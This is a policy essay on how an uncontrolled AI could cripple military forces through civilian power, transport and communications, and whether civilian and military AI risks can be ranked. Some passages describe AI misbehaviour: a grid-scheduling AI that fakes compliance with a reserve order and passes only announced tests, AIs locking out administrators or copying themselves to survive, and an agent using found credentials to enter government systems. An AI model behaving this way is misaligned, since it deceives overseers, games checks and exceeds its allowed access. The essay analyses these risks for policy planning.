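Germany has narrower laws from the 1960s that let the government direct electricity, transport, food, water and labour in wartime. Most of these powers become available only after parliament declares a state of tension or defence, or specifically approves their use. This could matter if the brigade's tanks landed at Bremerhaven and crossed Germany by train. The government could use these powers to put the train ahead of commercial traffic, but the brigade would probably arrive during a crisis, before parliament had voted.

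The three countries differ most in what they can require of workers. The US Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from its priority orders, so an official can order a utility to restore power but cannot use the act to stop its engineers from resigning. British emergency regulations cannot ban strikes. Germany's labour law can stop people from leaving jobs at utilities and transport companies. If only a few engineers know how to run a network by hand, keeping them at work could be more useful than giving their employer an order.

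### An owner who refuses

Legal powers work best when the equipment is sound and the owner does not want to run it. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, had state approval to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant on 31 May 2025. Eight days before that date, the energy secretary ordered that the plant stay available. The company complied, and by September 2026 the cost had reached $259 million, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*.

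The appeals court ruled against the government more than 15 months after the first order. Even then, the company said it would keep complying with the order in force, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid*. The department issued another order in November. The government kept the plant open for well over a year on a legal theory that the court rejected, which is much longer than a base with two weeks of fuel would need an owner to comply.

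An American company that refused to supply the military could face a court order or, under the Defense Production Act, criminal penalties, so such a refusal is one of the easier problems for the US government to solve. A foreign supplier is harder to compel. Israel, for example, had no obvious way to make Microsoft restore the services it had withheld from a military unit.

### An owner locked out of its own system

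Threatening a utility's managers with prison would achieve nothing if they wanted to obey an emergency order but an AI had changed the utility's passwords and kept opening its breakers. Delta Air Lines was in a similar position in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike file disrupted its computers for days. If the Pentagon had called up Delta's aircraft that week, the airline would have been willing to provide them but might not have been able to match crews to planes.

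An order can still help by bringing in an organisation whose systems work. Under section 202(c), the energy secretary could order a neighbouring utility to connect its lines and supply the base, if a usable route existed. Specialists could come from a mutual assistance programme described by the ESCC (the US electricity industry's council for working with government), in which more than 190 organisations help each other restore computer systems after cyberattacks. But if the same AI had entered many utilities at once, each would need its specialists for its own systems.

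The law can also make it easier for the utility to act. Its managers might hesitate to disconnect their control computers because running without them could break federal reliability standards. Section 215A protects a company from penalties if it has to break those standards to follow an emergency order, although people could still sue it for gross negligence. The government must try to give key staff temporary access to classified information about the emergency, which could help them find the intruder.

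A fair argument for emergency powers is that recovery always involves queues, and the law can move a military base to the front. Suppose an AI has damaged ten substations and the region has one suitable repair crew, which needs two days for each. If the base's substation is repaired last, its power returns on day 20, and a base with seven days of fuel goes 13 days without power. If it is repaired first, power returns on day 2, before the fuel runs out. The whole repair takes 20 days either way, but moving the base from last to first makes the areas served by the other nine substations each wait two days longer.

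Priority over fuel works in a similar way. If a tanker delivers another week of diesel to the base instead of a shopping centre, engineers have another week to remove the AI. A priority order could also give the base a transformer nearly finished for another customer. Emanuel and colleagues describe how officials used the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to steer scarce materials to the power projects that defence factories needed most. But if no suitable transformer exists, an order can only give the base the first one off the production line, perhaps years later.

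These benefits are large enough to justify the government deciding the order of repairs before an emergency. But they depend on someone having spare crews, fuel or equipment to redirect, and on engineers shutting the AI out before it can undo the repairs.

### A system that seems to obey

Suppose the energy secretary orders a utility to hold 30 megawatts in reserve for a military base. The managers pass the order to the AI that schedules their power stations, and their screens show the reserve in place. But the AI has already committed that power to the city, because running another generator would cost more. The error appears only when the base asks for the power and does not get it.

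Until then, nobody has a reason to use a stronger power. The managers believe they have complied and report that they have. Section 215A requires an actual disruption or an imminent danger of one, and the screens show neither. The president might lawfully be able to act if he knew the truth, but he would have to learn it from another source.

It can be hard to tell what an order achieved even when no AI is involved. In 2026 the Energy Department issued orders that let grid operators call on customers' backup generators, including those at data centres. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much the generators had run.

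The secretary could reduce the danger by writing a test into the order. The utility would deliver the full 30 megawatts to the base for an hour, and the base's staff would read their own meter. The test would expose the double promise if the city was drawing its full share at the time. An AI that behaved well only during tests could still pass, so the base would need to make some of its requests for power without warning.

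The Pentagon would have had a similar problem if it had forced Anthropic to retrain Claude. Even if the company had delivered a new model on time and in good faith, the model might still have refused certain tasks or done them badly. The government could have punished the company under the Defense Production Act for failing to deliver, but the Act gave officers no way to tell whether the model did what they had ordered.

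## Military systems built to run without civilian services

Emergency orders matter little to a force that can operate without the utility. Nuclear forces come closest to that independence because their designers assumed that an attack would knock out power stations and telephone exchanges in its first hour. This is a serious objection to the argument from civilian dependence, since a civilian collapse is least likely to disable the weapons that could kill the most people. An AI that blacked out half of the United States might strand the brigade bound for Poland but still leave the country able to destroy any attacker with nuclear weapons.

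### Submarines, silos and command aircraft

The US nuclear command, control and communications system carries warnings of attack to the president and the president's orders to nuclear weapons crews. It must operate at all times, including during and after an attack on the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). By some estimates it has 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space.

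| | Power when the grid fails | How long it lasts | What it still needs from civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarine at sea | Its own reactor | About 11 weeks on a normal patrol | Food, spare parts and dockyard work between patrols |
| Missile silos and launch centres | Diesel generators, then batteries | As long as lorries bring diesel, then hours | Diesel, public roads and spare parts |
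| Airborne command post | Its engines | Hours, or more than a day if it refuels in flight | Jet fuel, runways and airliner parts |

The United States has 14 missile submarines, which on average spend 77 days at sea and then 35 days in port. Each submarine's reactor runs for decades on one load of fuel and powers the machines that make oxygen and fresh water, so food limits how long a patrol can last. In 2014 one submarine stayed at sea for 140 days. A two-week blackout ashore would hardly affect the submarines on patrol, but if it lasted five months, nearly all of them would have to return to bases that need dockyard workers and cranes.

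Ordinary radio does not reach a submerged submarine, so the Navy sends orders from large land stations at very low frequencies, which penetrate a short way into seawater. If those stations fail, an E-6B aircraft can transmit the orders from a trailing wire several kilometres long. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Navy is upgrading the E-6B to last until fiscal 2038. The E-6B also serves as an airborne command post and can launch land-based missiles. Its successor, the E-130J, will only relay messages to submarines, and in 2025 the military was still studying which aircraft should take over the command post work.

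About 400 land-based missiles stand in silos in the northern and central United States. Underground crews control them over cables that the Air Force buried for the purpose and that do not depend on a telephone company. The connection can still fail. In October 2010, a faulty circuit card cut the crews' normal contact with 50 missiles in Wyoming for most of an hour.

### Protection against electromagnetic pulse

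Nuclear planners also had to allow for electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere releases gamma rays that knock electrons loose from the air below. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a burst of radio energy that can cover a continent. The fastest part of the pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and can burn out electronics. A much slower part drives currents through long power lines for minutes and can overheat transformers. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

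To protect a command post from an electromagnetic pulse, engineers build a continuous metal shell around it. Every incoming wire passes through a filter and a surge arrester, and air enters through narrow metal tubes that block radio waves. The shell has to enclose the generator too, because the public grid would probably fail. The US military standard calls for 80 decibels of shielding, which weakens the field by a factor of 10,000, so a pulse of 50,000 volts per metre outside would be 5 volts per metre inside. One corroded door seal, or one new cable without a filter, can ruin the protection, so staff have to keep testing it.

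The shell stops an electrical surge, but a false order sent over a fibre-optic cable would pass through as easily as a genuine one. Protection against electromagnetic pulse is therefore good evidence that a command post can outlast a blackout, but not that the people inside would recognise false data.

### What nuclear forces still take from civilians

The nuclear command system has two layers. The smaller one, often called the thin line, is designed to survive an attack and carries short orders over equipment such as the E-6B aircraft. The much larger everyday layer carries conference calls, satellite pictures and intelligence reports over fixed networks, some of which use lines the military leases from telephone companies. If civilian networks failed, the president could probably still order a launch but would know less about what had happened.

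The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), by a panel of Pentagon advisers, urged the military to divide up its forces so that key elements could survive a comprehensive cyberattack, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Defense Science Board Calls for Segmented Force Cyber Defense*. That advice implies that the Pentagon could not protect everything. James Miller, who co-chaired a later task force, told senators that the most important strike systems had to work even after the most advanced attack, according to Federal News Network. His list included guided-missile submarines and heavy bombers, so it covered some conventional strike forces as well. The task force also advised against making new nuclear weapons systems "networked by default".

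Another of the board's studies raised "deep concerns" about cyber and electronic attacks on national leaders' command systems, Inside Defense reported. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general opened an audit of cybersecurity in high-risk nuclear communications systems (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Project Announcement*, 2026). The study and the audit show that officials do not assume these systems are isolated, though neither shows that a civilian outage would stop a launch order.

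Modernisation could reduce that isolation. Until 2019, one of the Air Force's systems for sending launch orders used eight-inch floppy disks, which hackers could not reach over the internet. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon is now replacing many parts of the command system. Nuclear communications in space began as secret, state-owned systems, and Shabbir (2026), in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, warns against mixing them with other systems. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, examines the possibility of the military putting AI into the command system. If it did, any loss of control there would be a failure of military AI.

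The command aircraft also depend on civilian industry. The president's airborne command post, the E-4B, is a converted Boeing 747. Boeing no longer makes the 747, and the Air Force's contractor bought used airliners from Korean Air to build the E-4B's replacement.

These well-protected forces are a small part of the military. The 14 missile submarines each have two crews of about 155 people who take turns at sea, for a total of about 4,340 sailors, or about 0.3 per cent of the 1.3 million people on active duty. Missile crews, bomber crews and their support staff add tens of thousands more, but most of the force works at ordinary bases.

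### Microreactors

To give ordinary bases some of a submarine's independence, the Pentagon is paying companies to develop nuclear microreactors that factories can build and deliver.

| Programme | Output of each reactor | Status in autumn 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Pele | 1–2 megawatts | Under construction in Virginia; fuel already in Idaho | Electricity in 2028 |
| Army's Janus programme | 1–20 megawatts | Five companies and five bases chosen; site planning under way at Fort Benning, Georgia | First reactor running by 30 September 2028 |
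| Navy's reactor at Crane, Indiana | 1 megawatt | Company chosen | September 2028 |
| Air Force programme | 3–10 megawatts | Three developers chosen | At least one reactor by 2030 |

Pele is a transportable prototype reactor that fits into four shipping containers, according to *Project Pele Begins Taking Shape with Start of Core Manufacturing* (2025), an announcement by its manufacturer, BWXT. Power Magazine expected it to reach Idaho National Laboratory for testing in 2026, but the schedule has slipped to 2027 (BWXT, 2026).

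Janus is much larger. The Army will pay up to $2.2 billion over fiscal 2027 to 2031 and, with private money added, expects more than 20 reactors, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026). The companies will own and run the prototypes and receive government money only when they meet technical milestones. *Army to build microreactors at 5 bases* (McDermott and Daly, 2026) reports that the Army picked five companies in case one or more fail.

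A working microreactor would run far longer than a diesel generator without refueling. Generating one megawatt from diesel for 90 days burns about 150,000 gallons, 1.5 times what the planned tank at Fort Bragg's special operations compound would hold. Radiant, the company that will supply Fort Benning and Crane, says its one-megawatt reactor can run for up to five years on one load of fuel. But that design had not publicly demonstrated a sustained nuclear chain reaction by October 2026, according to TechRadar's *The US Navy is turning to a portable nuclear microreactor*.

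Reactors also stop for repairs. Fort Benning expects three one-megawatt reactors from Radiant. It could keep the essential equipment connected to them running with any one reactor off, as long as that equipment needed no more than two megawatts in total.

Microreactors would change the military's dependence on civilian companies but not end it. Radiant will install, operate and maintain the Fort Benning reactors, according to The Vanguard USA's *Fort Benning surveys site for three Radiant microreactors* (2026). It also refuels its reactors. The Air Force has chosen Radiant as a possible supplier too, according to Nuclear News' *Air Force selects three microreactor developers for ANPI* (2026). If the company found a dangerous flaw and shut down every reactor it had built, bases of all three services could be back on diesel the same day.

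Few bases will benefit soon. The Pentagon has about 500 in the continental United States, so 20 reactors could serve at most 4 per cent of them, and fewer if other bases also take three each. The Army says its bases will stay connected to the grid and that none will get all its power from the reactors.

### Computers that work disconnected

A base with its own electricity can still lose access to data stored in a cloud elsewhere. Armed forces therefore keep some computers that can work offline, with the programs, data and list of authorised users stored locally. A laptop with a full copy of the brigade's load plan is useless offline if it has to check the user's password with a distant server. Software may also check its licence over the internet, or stop working when a security certificate expires. Staff are likely to find such problems only if they work offline for several days.

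How long a disconnected copy stays useful depends on how fast the information in it changes. A repair manual copied last month is nearly as good as the current one, and a load plan is good until different ships are assigned. In heavy fighting, a list of spare parts may be wrong within days.

Disconnecting a system protects it better against an outage than against corrupted data, because an offline copy made after someone altered the records contains the alteration. Disconnected systems also need new software, which often arrives on a disk or memory stick. In 2008 malware on a memory stick got into classified US military networks that were separate from the internet, and the Pentagon took more than a year to clean them. But if a network really is cut off from the outside, an AI outside it cannot send new instructions to malware it has smuggled in, so the malware can do only what its maker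 planned in advance.

Ships and submarines carry their own computers, and many headquarters have closed networks. Supply is less well protected because it relies on unclassified systems shared with commercial carriers. An offline copy of the load plan would help a brigade leave its base, but it would not show the movement staff that the shipping line had since changed the sailing date.

### The 90-day standard

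On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced FORTRESS, a plan for every major US base to generate its own power. It is separate from Janus (Skinner, 2026, *Map shows US military bases preparing for major power outages*). Pentagon documents seen by Fox News Digital set a standard of operating for at least 90 days without outside electricity, water, fuel or communications, according to *FORTRESS sets 90-day self-sufficiency goal for US bases* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The plan also calls for reserves of munitions, spare parts, electronics and medical supplies, and for at least two sources of the most critical items.

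Ninety days is more than six times the 14-day minimum in the Pentagon's recent backup-power projects. It is also many times longer than a stoppage like Maersk's, but shorter than the years it can take to replace large transformers.

A stockpile lasts as long as planned only if planners have estimated consumption correctly. A 90-day supply of spare parts at the peacetime rate lasts 30 days if fighting triples demand. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the United States has lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025, a period that includes the war with Iran, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Janus Program Potential Support For Broader ‘Fortress America’ Energy Push*.

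Keeping staff on base is harder than storing fuel. Most US military families live off base, in towns that would also have no power or water, so technicians might stay at home with them. The base could take the families in, but if 10,000 people on essential duties brought 15,000 relatives, it would need two and a half times as much food and water for the same 90 days.

Hegseth promises in his memo that the programme will be fully operational "within months", according to WTKR's *FORTRESS America* (2026). That timeline is hard to believe. *What is FORTRESS?* (Cook, 2026) reports that a senior defence official conceded parts of the programme could take years, and in October the Pentagon was still assessing what its bases needed.

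No official cost estimate exists. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Prepares for Potential War* (2026) cites a projection by Air & Space Forces Magazine of "scores of billions of dollars, if not hundreds of billions". A rough calculation makes that plausible. The 12 construction projects in the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request for backup power average $57 million each. At that average, one project at each of 500 bases would cost $28.5 billion, and even the Fort Bragg project, which costs more than average, covers only one compound for 14 days.

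### Self-sufficient bases or a shared grid

The argument for spending the money on the public grid instead of on reactors for bases is that a base with its own power still needs ammunition, and the factories that make it rely on the grid. During the First World War, chemical and steel makers around Niagara Falls and Buffalo left idle production capacity that would have used about 15 megawatts, because they could not get the electricity, according to Emanuel and colleagues. The War Department concluded that there was enough generation but too few lines to carry the power to the factories. Days after the United States entered the Second World War, 11 utilities agreed to share power for aluminium production in Arkansas, which needed 120 megawatts when the state had only 100. Unlike a reactor on a base, new transmission lines today would also supply railways and ports.

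In *How the US can turn an energy emergency into an opportunity*, Warshel (2026) would rather move power generation onto the bases and have technology companies build data centres beside it. The companies could share the cost. But the base would then share its power supply with a very large civilian customer, and someone would have to decide in advance which would lose power first. The Atlantic Council favours a compromise in which microgrids on bases also support the surrounding towns, which might keep more of the base's staff at work.

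Whether to buy more backup power for a base should depend on how many days' worth it already has. The first 14 days for critical missions are good value, because few outages last longer. Going from 14 days to 90 at all 500 bases is much harder to justify, because trains, ports and families would have been without power for weeks, and a base that could still work would have trouble sending anything out. For most bases, the extra money would do more good if spent on transmission lines, spare transformers and equipment that lets utilities isolate a damaged part of the network. Nuclear command, missile warning and a few similar missions are exceptions, because losing them even once could be disastrous.

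### Nuclear forces without conventional reach

The second premise is that buffers run out before civilian services return. Unless the collapse lasts for months, this is false for submarines at sea and probably for the limited communications link that carries their orders. Whether it holds for missile fields depends on diesel deliveries. It is most likely to hold for a large overseas deployment, which needs railways, ports and shipping lines all to work. An uncontrolled AI could therefore leave a state with its nuclear forces intact but little ability to send an army abroad.

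A crisis may be safer if only conventional forces depend on civilian services than if nuclear forces do too. An enemy that is certain of retaliation has little to gain from a surprise nuclear attack. Leaders who know their submarines will survive have no need to fire early for fear of losing them. If a blackout prevents a state from moving its army for three weeks, the state also has time to discover that an AI, not its rival, caused the blackout.

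The opposing argument starts from the stability-instability paradox, the idea that two states may feel freer to fight smaller wars if they are sure neither will start a nuclear one. Suppose a government values seizing an island at 10 points and being driven off it by American forces at minus 40. If it sees a 60 per cent chance that those forces will come, the attempt is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 40, or minus 20. If blackouts in American ports cut that chance to 10 per cent, the attempt is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or plus 5. A further one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war, valued at minus 10,000, would lower the total to about minus 5. On these invented figures, the surviving nuclear force still deters the attack, but only if the attacker believes that Washington might start a nuclear war over an island.

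Washington might be tempted to make its threat of nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack more believable. The Defense Science Board's 2013 panel wanted to keep the threat of a nuclear strike to deter a major cyberattack, according to the Benton Institute's *Pentagon cyberdefenses weak, report warns*. The 2018 US nuclear policy also left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure. Such threats can deter a government, but an uncontrolled AI may not respond to them, and they could push leaders who blame the wrong culprit towards punishing a state that had done nothing.

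Isolated crews may also be unable to learn that a failure has a harmless cause. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one way the captain checks for this is by listening for BBC Radio 4. A long civilian outage could also silence the station, though the captain's other checks would probably show that there had been no attack.

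The danger depends largely on whether the rival state is in the same position. An AI that spread through widely used commercial software would probably damage ports in many countries, as NotPetya did, and neither side could then easily exploit the other's weakness. If only one state lost the ability to move its forces and its rivals could see this, the crisis would probably become more dangerous, because the rivals would have a reason to act quickly and the state's leaders would have few choices between accepting the loss and making a nuclear threat. Keeping at least some conventional forces able to move would be safer, for example by making sure that one port and one railway route could run by hand on their own power. Making nuclear forces less secure would not help, since leaders who feared losing them might use them sooner.

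## Whether civilian and military AI risks can be ranked separately

A government with limited money for AI safety may want to know whether civilian or military AI poses the greater risk. One view is that the armed forces are the most dangerous place to lose control of AI, because they have to act fast and a failure in an AI weapon could kill people within seconds. Another view puts civilian infrastructure first because so many people depend on it. A third is that the two can't be ranked because each depends on the other. A failure of civilian AI could, for example, strand a brigade at a port. Most writers on the subject argue only that one danger is serious, not that it is the greatest.

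### The case for the military

In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who writes about autonomous weapons, warns of "flash wars" that spiral out of control as quickly as a flash crash in the stock market. A stock exchange can halt trading after a crash, but no comparable body can halt fighting between two enemies. Scharre argues that armed forces may not want to take people out of decisions but fear losing to an enemy whose AI acts faster. If two opposing systems together make one move every two seconds, and a commander needs ten minutes to understand what is happening, the systems will have made 300 moves before the commander gives a first order.

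In the AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*, the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, calls the speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting" because the models are so inaccurate. Her objection applies even if people keep full control of the AI.

According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), war could also make people more likely to deploy AI that they cannot fully control, and to give it dangerous powers where mistakes are hard to detect. The paper presents this as the most speculative of its three hypotheses, since there is little direct evidence. The same could happen at a civilian port that had lost half its staff to mobilisation.

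Researchers at RAND think AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, and nuclear deterrence and human oversight restrain them. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that AI will start a war, but they are less reassuring about an uncontrolled weapon in a war that has already begun.

Lethal authority is the strongest argument for ranking military AI risks above civilian ones. A port scheduling system can cause deaths indirectly, but people may have days to prevent them, whereas nobody can reverse a missile strike.

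### The case for civilian infrastructure

An AI that runs a power network affects every hospital, waterworks and military base connected to it, whereas a missile battery threatens only what is in range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms among the critical environments for AI.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, people are more likely to lose control gradually than all at once, as models influence social and economic decisions. If so, the loss could be hard to notice because it would be spread across thousands of companies, each seeing only a small part. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists cascading infrastructure failure among the ways AI could make civilisation more fragile, possibly to the point of extinction, without any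 AI taking over. But the overview is about misuse and only lists possibilities, so it is weak evidence about how likely a loss of control is to end this way.

Bengio's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* describes how an AI with a self-preservation goal might copy itself across the internet and use cyberattacks to influence people. This supports the argument from reach, but it also makes the AI's starting point less important, because an AI that escaped from a military laboratory could spread through the same civilian networks.

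A failure can also spread widely without doing much damage. An hour without power harms a town much less than a missile strike, and nuclear forces can largely operate without civilian services. The case for ranking infrastructure risks highly is therefore strongest for long failures that affect many services at once.

### Counting the published scenarios

Stix and colleagues estimated costs for 12 scenarios. Four end in human extinction, two in pandemics, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and human manipulation.

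Two of the scenarios are set in critical infrastructure and two in the military. Stix and colleagues added AI research and development as a third high-stakes setting because companies and researchers were paying it more attention, not because of the count. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, cite Stix and colleagues as finding that scenarios cluster around AI laboratories, the military and infrastructure, a stronger claim than the count supports.

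The equal counts for the military and infrastructure are weak evidence about risk, because they reflect which scenarios people chose to write about. Three of the four scenarios also come from one blog post by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. The table shows those three, with Stix and colleagues' cost estimates.

| Scenario | Where the AI works | Estimated cost | Effect in the other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
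| AI causes blackouts to balance the grid | Electricity systems | $2.3 trillion | The AI targets military bases as inefficient users of power |
| A security AI locks out administrators | Government, banking, health care and transport | $13.3 trillion | No military effect described |
| An AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones | Armed forces | $5.5 trillion | Fighting disrupts trade routes |

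Two of the three scenarios cross between civilian and military settings, in opposite directions. The blackout scenario is closest to the argument from civilian dependence, because a civilian AI with no military aim ends up acting against bases. China also blames the United States for the AI and threatens to intervene.

The cost estimates do not settle the ranking. The estimate for the security AI ranges widely, from $1.3 trillion to $25.4 trillion, because it scales up the damage from two very different hurricanes to the whole United States. The estimate for the drone scenario runs from $1 trillion to $10 trillion and counts only the disruption to trade, not the direct costs of fighting, so all of the measured cost of this military failure is economic.

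Expert opinion does not offer a firm ranking either. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to rank five scenarios in which an AI persuades someone at an AI laboratory to weaken human control. Nearly every scenario received every rank from most to least risky. The sample was small, and the survey covered only persuasion. But if specialists disagree this much about risks inside one kind of organisation, a precise ranking of risks in the army against risks in the power grid would deserve little trust.

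### Dependence in both directions

The third position starts from the links between civilian and military settings. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) write that AI is increasingly intertwined with economic competitiveness, military power and the interests of a few technology companies. In an article reposted by Hot Air (2022), Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described how a single fault could silence communications, after which economic activity could stop and leaders without information could start to miscalculate. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the result will have many causes and no single decisive event.

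These writers give reasons to expect mixed causes, but they don't quite show that a ranking is impossible. A stronger reason to doubt that the risks can be ranked separately is that civilian services also depend on the military. The US Space Force runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast precise time as well as position. Telephone companies use the time to synchronize their transmitters, and grid operators use it to compare measurements made at the same instant in distant places.

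In January 2016 the US Air Force, which then ran GPS, made an error while retiring an old satellite. Part of the broadcast time was wrong by 13 microseconds, and some telecommunications companies had problems for about 12 hours. On a 60-hertz power grid, 13 microseconds is about 0.3 degrees of one cycle, which most grid measurements can tolerate. Some mobile networks need neighbouring transmitters to be synchronised to within about 3 microseconds, so a 13-microsecond error could disrupt them.

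The GPS error did not involve AI. But suppose the Space Force let an AI manage the satellites' clocks and then lost control of it. Mobile networks might fail, leaving a utility's repair crews unable to coordinate after a storm. A base could then stay without power because of a military failure that reached it through two civilian companies. Accurate local clocks would give the companies hours or days to respond.

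*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that autonomous cyberweapons are a credible route to catastrophe and that both AI-safety advocates and military ethicists have neglected them. This is an argument for taking military AI more seriously, but the harm it describes from an escaped weapon falls on civilian infrastructure. It proposes analogue backup as one defence.

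A civilian AI can also gain control of military systems with permission. In a fictional scenario in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, an AI that has made most Americans rich asks for control of all US defence systems and gets it. A Chinese AI sees this as a threat and responds within 12 hours.

Even the response to a failure can cross between civilian and military settings. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidents, which automatic circuit-breakers might stop, from cases in which an AI resists. For the worst cases of resistance, he considers shutting down power and production, despite the catastrophic damage, to prevent something worse. If the AI had escaped from a military programme, the government might therefore have to cut power to its own bases to contain it.

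### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented to show how a ranking can change with the assumptions. Suppose that over some period there is a 1 per cent chance that a failure of military AI disables a force. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance of losing control of civilian AI, and that 30 per cent of such losses disable the force. The chance that the force is disabled through the civilian route is then 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent.

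If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one disables the force is

1 − (0.99 × 0.985) = 0.02485

or about 2.5 per cent. About 60 per cent of the military harm then starts in civilian AI, even though a civilian failure usually leaves the force unharmed. The result depends heavily on the 30 per cent figure. If more backup power and spare parts cut it to 20 per cent, the two routes would be equal, and below that the military route would be larger.

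Now suppose that the force and civilian companies use the same commercial model, and that one flaw in it accounts for half a percentage point of each figure. When that flaw causes a failure, it affects both routes at once. The military route alone now contributes 0.5 per cent, the civilian route alone 1.0 per cent and the shared flaw 0.5 per cent, for a total of about 2.0 per cent.

The total has fallen because some of the failures now overlap, but the overlap also makes it more likely that both routes fail together. The chance of that was 0.01 × 0.015, or about 1 in 6,700, when the routes were independent, and it is about 1 in 200 with the shared flaw. A force that planned to use its own AI when a civilian service failed would be much more likely to find that neither worked.

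The shared half percentage point belongs to neither setting alone, so the comparison depends on where an analyst assigns it. Assigning it to the military puts both settings at 1.0 per cent, while assigning it to civilian AI makes the civilian share three times the military share, at 1.5 per cent against 0.5 per cent.

The calculation also measures only the chance of disabling a force. It leaves out civilians harmed by the 70 per cent of civilian failures that never reach the force, and anyone killed by a military AI that keeps working but attacks the wrong target. Including these harms could change the ranking in either direction.

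### Where control is lost and who could have kept it

Much of the disagreement comes from using one label, "military" or "civilian", for three different facts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an earlier framework for global catastrophes that can be adapted to separate them. The framework distinguishes the critical systems affected, how the harm spreads and the failures of prevention.

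| Case | Where control is lost | Where harm appears | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face in 2026 | OpenAI's test systems | Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI, whose staff let the test continue after an alert |
| Fictional blackout scenario | Electricity systems | Homes, businesses and bases | Utilities that gave the AI its authority |
| Hypothetical escaped cyberweapon | A military network | Utilities, then the bases they supply | The force that built it, and utilities with manual controls |
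| Hypothetical flaw in a shared model | Companies and armed forces | Both | Mainly the developer |

More than one party can be responsible for preventing even a minor incident. Hindustan Times reports that an OpenAI agent used login details it had found online to reach public data at the US Census Bureau. OpenAI could have restricted the agent, and whoever controlled the account could have changed the password. According to VietNamNet's *Hệ thống AI của OpenAI xâm nhập các website chính phủ Mỹ*, a summary of a New York Times report, US Navy systems recorded similar probes by AI models. The summary does not identify whose models they were, so it is only weak evidence that civilian AI has entered military networks.

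### Why separate rules can still help

The best objection to the third position is that civilian and military settings have different operators, laws and powers, so policymakers need to distinguish between them even if the risks are connected. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues for rules specific to lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. A port's scheduling system doesn't need such rules because it controls no weapons. Similarly, an article in the US Army War College's War Room (2026) describes an American expectation that AI will assist commanders but not make decisions such as whether to use lethal force.

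Some rules for AI do not depend on ranking civilian and military risks. Stix and colleagues say that people should refuse to give AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards. A government can accept that advice without first deciding whether nuclear weapons are more dangerous than power grids. Competitive pressures also differ between the military and civilian sectors. A RAND (2026) essay on AI competition treats the military race and the race to adopt AI across the economy as "related but distinct".

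The objection refutes the claim that the distinction is meaningless. It also allows a ranking, provided that the analyst first specifies the harm and how to count shared causes. In the invented example, civilian AI contributes at least as much as military AI to the chance that the force is disabled, however the analyst assigns the shared flaw. The third position does rule out a single ranking that holds for every kind of harm.

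Separate rules can also leave nobody checking whether a flaw in a model shared by the military and utilities would affect both, even if each set of rules works as intended. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and a utility regulator has little reason to ask which military missions would stop if the power failed. Governments could keep separate rules for weapons and utilities but require developers to report serious flaws to both military and civilian customers.

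When deciding what to fund, it is more useful to compare measures than to compare civilian and military settings. In the version of the example with a shared flaw, halving the failures that come only from military AI would lower the total risk to the force by about 0.25 percentage points. Halving those that come only from civilian AI, perhaps by storing more fuel and parts, would lower it by about 0.5 points, as would removing the shared flaw. If these two measures cost the same, removing the flaw would be better because it would also protect civilians who have no military stockpile to fall back on.
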